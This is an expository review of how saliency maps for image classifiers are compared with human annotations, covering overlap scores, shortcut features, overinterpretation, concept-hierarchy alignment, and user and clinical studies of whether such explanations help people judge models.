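Combining annotations can hide a systematic difference between groups of annotators. Suppose six dermatologists mark the border of a mole and four mark its centre, and the two regions are equally large and don't overlap. A majority vote keeps only the border, so a classifier that uses exactly the centre has an IoU of 0, although four of the ten experts agree with it. Scoring the classifier against each expert and averaging the results gives an IoU of 0.4. Scoring it against both regions combined gives 0.5.

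If the six annotators in the majority had trained at one hospital and the other four at another, comparing a saliency map with the majority vote would measure its agreement with the first hospital's habits. Keeping the individual annotations lets the analyst report a score for each group and check whether annotators agree more with their own group than with the other.

### An apple recognised by its redness

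Even a careful annotation doesn't show which property of a region matters. Suppose every apple in a training set is red and nothing else in the set is red. A classifier could learn to answer "apple" for anything red. On a photograph of a red apple, a faithful saliency map would cover the apple, its IoU with the annotation would be close to 1, and the prediction would count as human aligned.

The fault might appear in another category. If the classifier called a tomato an apple, the map would cover the tomato, and the prediction would be a confuser. But the analyst would see this only if the test set contained tomatoes. Testing green apples would also help, as would recolouring a red apple and rerunning the classifier. These tests change one property while keeping the region in place, which an overlap score can't do.

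The same problem occurs in text. Boggust and colleagues report that a network correctly predicted a beer's appearance rating from the single word "beautiful". The word was in the annotated sentence, but the network seemed to have learned it as general praise. To test this, an analyst could move "beautiful" into a sentence about taste and see whether the predicted appearance rating stays high.

A classifier might rely on a mole's irregular border, its uneven colour or simply its dark shade. If a clinic's camera produced darker photographs, a classifier that relied on shade could fail, even though its saliency maps had always matched the human segmentations.

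### Evidence that people can't see

A model can also use real evidence that means nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they used their SIS procedure to find the 5% of pixels (about 51 of 1,024) that best preserved the network's prediction, and replaced all the others with zeros.

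The table gives accuracy on test photographs. The last two columns are for new networks that saw only 5% of each photograph in both training and testing.

| Network | Full photographs | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
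| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 photographs from the selected pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on the full photographs.

Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation, because the networks treat pixels without recognisable content as strong evidence for a class. They consider it a pathology that could make a network fail on photographs from another source. The subsets sufficient for wrong predictions were also smaller than those for correct ones, though the networks were less confident when they were wrong. A less confident network would normally need more pixels to reach the same threshold.

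But Carter and colleagues also describe the patterns as valid statistical signals. The selected pixels are unaltered parts of real photographs, and a new network trained on them can classify photographs it has never seen. On this reading, the networks have learned regularities that people don't notice, and people's inability to use them doesn't make them invalid.

The selection procedure complicates both readings because it chose the pixels using a network that had seen the whole photograph. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal that network's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar leak in text, where the positions of highlighted words partly revealed a system's decision. Results for new networks trained on the selected pixels may thus overstate how much information those pixels contain by themselves. Random pixels can't leak an answer this way, and networks trained on them still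 reached 50 to 54%, so sparse pixels do carry some real signal.

SIS also finds pixels that are sufficient for a prediction, but the network may use others when given the full photograph. Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected for one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18 trained the same way from a different random start, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Evidently, many different subsets of pixels can support the same answer, and different networks respond to different subsets.

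Some evidence suggests that relying on more pixels helps a network classify corrupted photographs. When the researchers randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels in training and testing, sufficient subsets grew. ResNet20's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on photographs with blur, noise or other corruption, but fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary ones. However, training with missing pixels may also prepare a network for noise directly, so the larger subsets may not be the cause of the improvement.

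Overlap scores can make a model's reasoning look more like a person's than it is. If a few dozen scattered pixels, all on a dog, are enough for the model to classify the image correctly, they count as a sufficient subset, just as the dog's face would. But a person could recognise the dog from the face and not from the scattered pixels.

### When context is sound evidence

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient pixels often lay near the edges of the photograph, outside the object. They were mostly on the plate's outline and the table for a pizza, and included bamboo for a giant panda. Overlap scores penalise a model for using these pixels, just as they penalise a lesion classifier for using a coloured patch. But people use context too, and a rule against it would also penalise a model for identifying a puck from the ice rink.

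A better test is whether the correlation between the context and the label would hold where the model will be used, which depends on what produces the correlation.

| Context | Why it accompanies the label | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks under a streetcar | Streetcars run on tracks | A camera that also films empty tracks |
| Bamboo around a panda | Pandas eat bamboo | Photographs of bamboo groves without pandas |
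| Ruler beside a malignant mole | Dermatologists measure moles they already suspect | A clinic that measures every mole, or none |
| Coloured patch beside a benign mole | The way the archive collected its photographs | Any clinic that uses patches for malignant moles too |

The patch fails the test most clearly. Suppose a clinic puts patches beside 10% of all moles, whatever the diagnosis. A patch would then be no evidence about the diagnosis, and a classifier that answers "benign" whenever an image contains one would miss 10% of melanomas for that reason alone.

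Relying on the tracks is easier to justify, but it can still cause errors, depending on where the images come from. In a photograph from a travel album, tracks make a streetcar more likely. A fixed camera above a tram line films the same tracks all day, so they don't help determine whether a streetcar is there at a given moment. A network that had rarely seen empty tracks in training might detect streetcars in that footage when there are none.

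If a model is supposed to inform a judgement, its evidence should also not come from that same judgement. A classifier that relies on rulers in photographs of moles can fail this condition. In a clinic where dermatologists still measure only suspicious moles, the correlation between rulers and malignancy would hold, and the classifier might be accurate. But it would partly be returning the dermatologist's own suspicion as if it were a second opinion.

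An analyst can test the model on examples from the setting where it will be used, including some where the usual link between context and label doesn't hold. An outline of the object can help identify predictions that need this test, but it can't replace the test. The outline may even exclude medical evidence, since a dermatologist who tried Shared Interest noted that cancerous cells can lie in the skin beyond the visible lesion.

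### Three questions about one husky

A faithful map and a careful annotation can also differ because they answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) classifies these questions in two ways. A question can be about one answer by itself ("why husky?") or compare it with an alternative ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It can also be about a single class or a broader group ("why dog?"). Some questions compare two groups, as in "why car and not truck?".

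Fur texture can help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but may be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Analysts can use many existing saliency methods for both kinds of question by changing the score they explain. They can explain the husky score minus the shih-tzu score to answer "why husky and not shih-tzu?", or the sum of the scores for all dog breeds to answer "why dog?".

In the simplified example below, the classifier chooses between only these two breeds, and each region adds a fixed amount to each breed's score.

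| Region | Why husky? | Shih-tzu score | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the head and body | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Fur | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| Snow in the background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dog's shape matters most to "why husky?" and "why dog?", but it contributes nothing to the choice between the breeds. That choice depends entirely on the fur, which contributes nothing to "why dog?". The saliency maps for all three questions are faithful to the same classifier and photograph.

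No single annotation suits all of them. If the annotator marked only the fur, the map for the choice between breeds would match well, but a correct map for "why dog?" would not. An outline of the whole dog would contain the most important region in every map, so a high SC couldn't show whether the classifier distinguished the breeds by sensible features. The annotation and the saliency map therefore need to address the same question. This matters less for a classifier with only two outputs, such as benign and malignant. Their probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

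Elisha and colleagues propose four faithfulness measures for these kinds of maps. They black out the most salient pixels in steps of 10% and record how the probabilities of the relevant classes change. On the measure for contrasts between two classes, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients scored 13.5, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, scored highest at 25.1.

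They also found higher scores for questions about groups than for questions about single classes, and concluded that groups are easier to explain. That conclusion is doubtful because the measures use different formulas, so the same score may not mean the same thing in each. The evaluation also didn't include a user study, so it doesn't show which of these questions people have in mind when they look at a map.

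### Comparing concepts instead of regions

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relates concepts to each other as people do, for example by treating oaks and maples as more alike than oaks and elephants. It uses the model's output probabilities instead of comparing regions, so it needs neither a saliency map nor an annotation of each photograph. Three of the four researchers had worked on *Shared Interest*.

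People's knowledge enters as a graph that links specific concepts to broader ones. For every photograph, the method does the following:

1. Assign the model's probability for each class to the matching concept in the graph.
2. Add up the probabilities of related classes to get the probability of the broader concept above them, so that "tree" receives the total for all kinds of tree.
3. Compare the model's uncertainty at the two levels.

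The uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where v is the probability of each concept at that level. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one concept. The abstraction match is the average reduction in entropy over a set of photographs:

Abstraction match = average of (H across specific concepts − H across broader concepts)

Boggust and colleagues show three photographs for which a network split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three classes. The table gives the entropies in bits for an exact split, assuming the shark received the 60%.

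| Classes the network considered | Entropy across classes | Entropy across broader concepts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Three classes from unrelated groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

For the first photograph, the network predicts a tree with high confidence, but with low confidence about which kind. For the last, its uncertainty doesn't fit the human categories. It may have learned, for example, to relate elephants to mushrooms because both are grey.

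This could let the method expose the apple classifier that relies on redness. If the network's probability often spread from apples to roses and poppies, which are red but not fruit, the analyst would have reason to suspect that it relies on colour, even though an overlap score would stay high.

The network in this experiment, a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-100, was 67.7% accurate. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups. On photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the network's uncertainty disappeared when its predictions were counted by group ("people") instead of by class. Across the whole test set, nearly half of its decisions were confident in either a single class or a single group, and these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. The error rate was therefore roughly 12% for these decisions and a little over 50% for the rest.

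Much of that difference may have little to do with human concepts. The well-aligned decisions include all those where the network was confident in one class, and networks are usually more accurate when they are confident. A fairer comparison would use only uncertain predictions to test whether confusion within a group is less harmful than confusion between groups.

The method also can't assess predictions that have no uncertainty. If a classifier gives "apple" a probability of 1 because the object is red, the entropy is 0 at both levels and can't be reduced. A lesion classifier whose only outputs are "benign" and "malignant" has almost no relations between concepts to examine, so this method would not reveal that it uses a coloured patch.

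People no longer have to annotate each photograph, but they have to supply the graph and agree on it. Some fields already have one. For a dataset of hospital records, Boggust and colleagues used an international classification of diseases and procedures with 21,116 concepts on seven levels. Other graphs are less suitable. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes in every group, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary sets. It also separates sharks from whales because sharks are fish, although they look alike in a tiny photograph. A network that confuses them departs from the biology but may match what most people would see.

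Experts can disagree about concepts as well as regions. Boggust and colleagues note that doctors form different categories through their training and experience, and that a formal graph of concepts favours knowledge that is easy to write down. A high score shows that the model's categories match those of the people who made the graph, so an analyst still has to decide whether those categories suit the task.

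## Whether the comparison helps people judge a model

An overlap score is useful if it helps someone judge a model better. Boggust and colleagues describe three uses of Shared Interest. A dermatologist assessed a melanoma classifier, a machine-learning researcher revisited an earlier analysis, and the team demonstrated a tool for probing an image classifier.

### A dermatologist, a researcher and an otterhound

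For the dermatologist, Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to label ISIC photographs "malignant" or "benign". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.822. They used LIME to produce the saliency sets and ISIC's lesion outlines as annotations. For 30 minutes, they showed the dermatologist examples from each Shared Interest category and asked open questions, and the dermatologist suggested what to look at next.

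The malignant lesions in the human-aligned category gave the dermatologist some trust in the classifier. The context-dependent images, where S extended into the surrounding skin, were especially interesting to the dermatologist because cancer can extend past the visible border. The dermatologist wondered whether the classifier had detected changes too subtle for people to see. The sufficient subsets caused some concern, since parts of the lesion outside S also showed signs of cancer. In the end, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model," because so many predictions seemed to rely on artifacts or distant skin, though a few would have been tolerable.

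The idea about subtle changes needs checking, because LIME's fixed cutoff of five super-pixels can extend S into skin that hardly affected the prediction. The rejection is easier to believe, given what Nauta and colleagues found in photographs from the same archive, but Boggust and colleagues don't report editing out the artifacts to see whether the predictions changed.

They argue that a random selection of images might have missed the problem. The chance of that depends on how common the problem was. If 10% of predictions relied on artifacts, a random sample of 20 images would include at least one of them 88% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be 18%, and sorting would help much more. But a screen full of sufficient-context images looks alarming whether the category makes up 2% of the dataset or 40%, so an analyst should also check how many images it contains.

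The researcher, one of the creators of SIS, spent 45 minutes with beer reviews rated for appearance. In the original analysis, the SIS team had skimmed a large unsorted file of reviews. This time, the researcher saw immediately that SC was high for most reviews and took this as a sign that SIS had found meaningful words. But some of those words were general praise, such as "beautiful", and still raised SC because they lay inside the annotation. The researcher had noticed before that the network relied on positive words, but had not picked out particular ones as quickly.

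The researcher also found incomplete and incorrect annotations that the original analysis had missed. This is the session's most reliable finding because anyone can check the annotations against the review, whether or not the saliency map is faithful.

The probing tool computes a Vanilla Gradients map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and lists the classes whose maps best fit the region a user has brushed over. Brushing over an otterhound's face and body returned three dog breeds, none of them "otterhound". Brushing over only the head or the snout also returned dog breeds. About 120 of the classes are dog breeds, so three classes picked at random would all be dogs only about once in 600 tries. The tool had evidently found something specific to dogs, but a user couldn't tell from the region which breed the network recognised.

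Brushing over a person's hand in an image returned the labels "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". Boggust and colleagues suggest checking whether the network relies too heavily on hands to recognise these objects. An analyst could do this by testing the network on photographs that show a cleaver but no hand.

The case studies show that grouping examples can speed up an analysis and suggest new hypotheses. Each session had only one participant and there was no comparison group, so they can't show that Shared Interest leads to better verdicts. Nobody checked whether the dermatologist's verdict was right, either. A stronger test would use several classifiers, some with known shortcuts, and randomly assign analysts to see either sorted examples or a random selection. The researchers could then count how often each group rejected the classifiers with shortcuts.

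### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Larger experiments have tested saliency maps by themselves, without overlap scores. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image network's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some participants also saw one of the following:

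- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the class score high
- a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly

The network was right about a third of the photographs and wrong about another third. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

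| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Participants did about as well with the prominent-object map, even though it contains no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, participants shown Grad-CAM did slightly worse than those shown only the classifier's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those shown extremal perturbation or similar photographs did significantly worse than the confidence-only group.

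The maps look more helpful when the adversarial photographs are left out and the other results are weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. On ImageNet, participants with heatmaps then reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for those shown only the model's confidence. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence reached 80.8%. On dog breeds, however, the same kind of rule reached 81.1% and beat the participants with heatmaps.

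Part of the gain on ImageNet may come from people being more willing to agree with the network. Nguyen and colleagues found that people accepted more of its labels when they saw any explanation except the prominent-object map. The invented figures below show how this can raise accuracy even if people become worse at spotting errors.

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85% | 90% |
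| Wrong labels accepted | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy if 80% of labels are correct | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy if a third of labels are correct | 75% | 70% |

With the map, this person accepts 5 percentage points more of the correct labels but 10 percentage points more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy still rises if more than two-thirds of the labels are correct, because the additional correct labels they accept then outnumber the additional wrong ones.

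Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people were more accurate with maps that matched the human-drawn box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with a map's IoU score and 0.21 with its Pointing Game score. The IoU score therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

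This is good evidence against choosing a saliency method for its overlap score and assuming that it will help users. It is weaker evidence about Shared Interest, because the correlations cover only photographs that the network had labelled correctly and can't show whether low overlap helps people notice a wrong label. Some maps also had as few as two viewers, which makes the accuracy for each photograph noisy and probably weakens the correlations.

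Even people experienced with saliency methods didn't seem to do better with Grad-CAM than with similar training photographs. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% on ImageNet photographs, and the six who saw similar training photographs averaged 76.7%. These groups are too small to give a precise estimate.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Judging a label requires some knowledge of the subject as well as the model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2022) tried to isolate knowledge of the model in experiments with 1,150 participants, by asking them to predict a classifier's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

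Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the answers for seven new images without seeing any maps. They did this three times, with five more examples each time. A control group saw maps of visually prominent regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. The researchers scored a saliency method after K examples as

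Utility-K = accuracy of people trained with the maps / accuracy of people trained without them

A value above 1 means the maps helped. The table gives accuracy in the last of the three tests. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Task | No map | Control map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
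| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The husky classifier relied on background such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, which had an overall utility of 1.34, made this easy to see. An overlap score should also expose such a classifier, since its saliency maps would mostly miss the animal. SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but none of the six methods helped with the foxes.

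Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. If the ears distinguish the foxes, for example, people can't tell from a map that marks the ears whether to look at their shape or their size. The maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. The evidence comes from only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed to this result. Overlap scores also don't show what a classifier found in a region, as with the apple classifier that relied on redness.

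A more faithful method wasn't necessarily more helpful. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion and found that the relationship between faithfulness and utility was, if anything, weakly negative. Even if deletion measured faithfulness perfectly, people would still have to work out the classifier's rule from the map.

### Trust and warranted trust

Many studies ask people how much they trust a model after seeing its explanations. A higher rating is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. People should trust a reliable model more than an unreliable one, and a correct prediction more than a wrong one.

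Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, made saliency maps look cleaner by using adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after someone has altered the images to mislead it. This training tends to concentrate the saliency on fewer pixels. One version also blurs some of the network's internal feature maps.

The researchers showed Vanilla Gradients maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5, without knowing which network produced the map. The accuracy figures are for unaltered images.

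| Training | Average trust | Accuracy, clothing images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students' trust ratings were more than a point higher for the networks with cleaner maps, although those networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate. The higher ratings could still be reasonable for someone worried about deliberate attacks, since adversarial training raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 54.3%. But the students were rating the maps, and many of their comments were about how the maps looked. They called the ordinary maps noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better.

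On these two datasets, a test that removed the most salient pixels found little difference in faithfulness between the three networks' Vanilla Gradients maps. Bhusal and colleagues also didn't test whether the students trusted correct classifications more than wrong ones. The ratings therefore show that cleaner maps are more convincing, but not that they help people decide when to trust a network.

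Confidence scores can raise trust without improving judgement. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a breast-cancer system with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust, but also led them to rely on the system too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used confidence scores as the baseline in their experiment, so a map that does no worse than that baseline isn't necessarily safe.

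People's stated trust in a model may also differ from how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about an AI system's advice but relied on it anyway. A better measure is how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Evidence from clinicians

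Few clinical studies have measured whether the comparison helps people judge a model. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used saliency methods, and some used similar cases or medical concepts. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

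| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against accepting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Both studies with a positive effect on safety used explanations designed to make clinicians think more carefully. Two of the other four found that explanations made safety worse. The evidence is also weak overall, because about two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

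The figure for diagnostic decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations. In one of the 23 positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, so the study is much stronger evidence that the predictions helped than that the maps did. In a test during real emergency care, 45 physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM maps didn't change their diagnoses.

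Results for melanoma are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 photographs each, first with an AI system's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

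Unlike a saliency map alone, these explanations named the features that a model trained on dermatologists' annotations had found in the lesion, as well as marking where they were. The names may supply the information about "what" that people lacked in the fox experiment. However, the dermatologists always saw the photographs first without the explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the photographs a second time.

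The same problem affects a result for Grad-CAM. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and reading took about a quarter less time. The maps also agreed well with the radiologists' lesion masks, with an average IoU of 0.72. But the radiologists might have been faster and more accurate on a second reading even without heatmaps. A fairer comparison would have half the radiologists start with the heatmaps, or give each group different scans.

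Radiologists can also reject a model because its maps look wrong. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists found the saliency maps of a muscle-disease model "very broad and generic", and the maps' overlap scores were also low. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. As with the dermatologist's rejection of the melanoma classifier, this distrust may have been warranted, but the model could also have used the right muscles without the maps showing it.

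Overlap may be more useful as a warning about individual predictions. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared heatmaps with the positions of polyps in images of the bowel. All four algorithms tested were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp, a measure equivalent to GTC. The study recommends that doctors aim for an image whose heatmap covers as much of the polyp as possible, which goes further than the finding supports. Clear views of large polyps, for instance, might produce both better coverage and better diagnoses, and moving the camera until the heatmap covers more of the polyp wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong diagnosis.

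*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) describes similar advice for ultrasound. The heatmaps focused on important features inside the tumour when the model classified a case correctly, but often missed them when it didn't. The researchers therefore advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edge. They compared radiologists' diagnoses with and without the whole system, so the results don't show whether this advice helped anyone catch a mistake.
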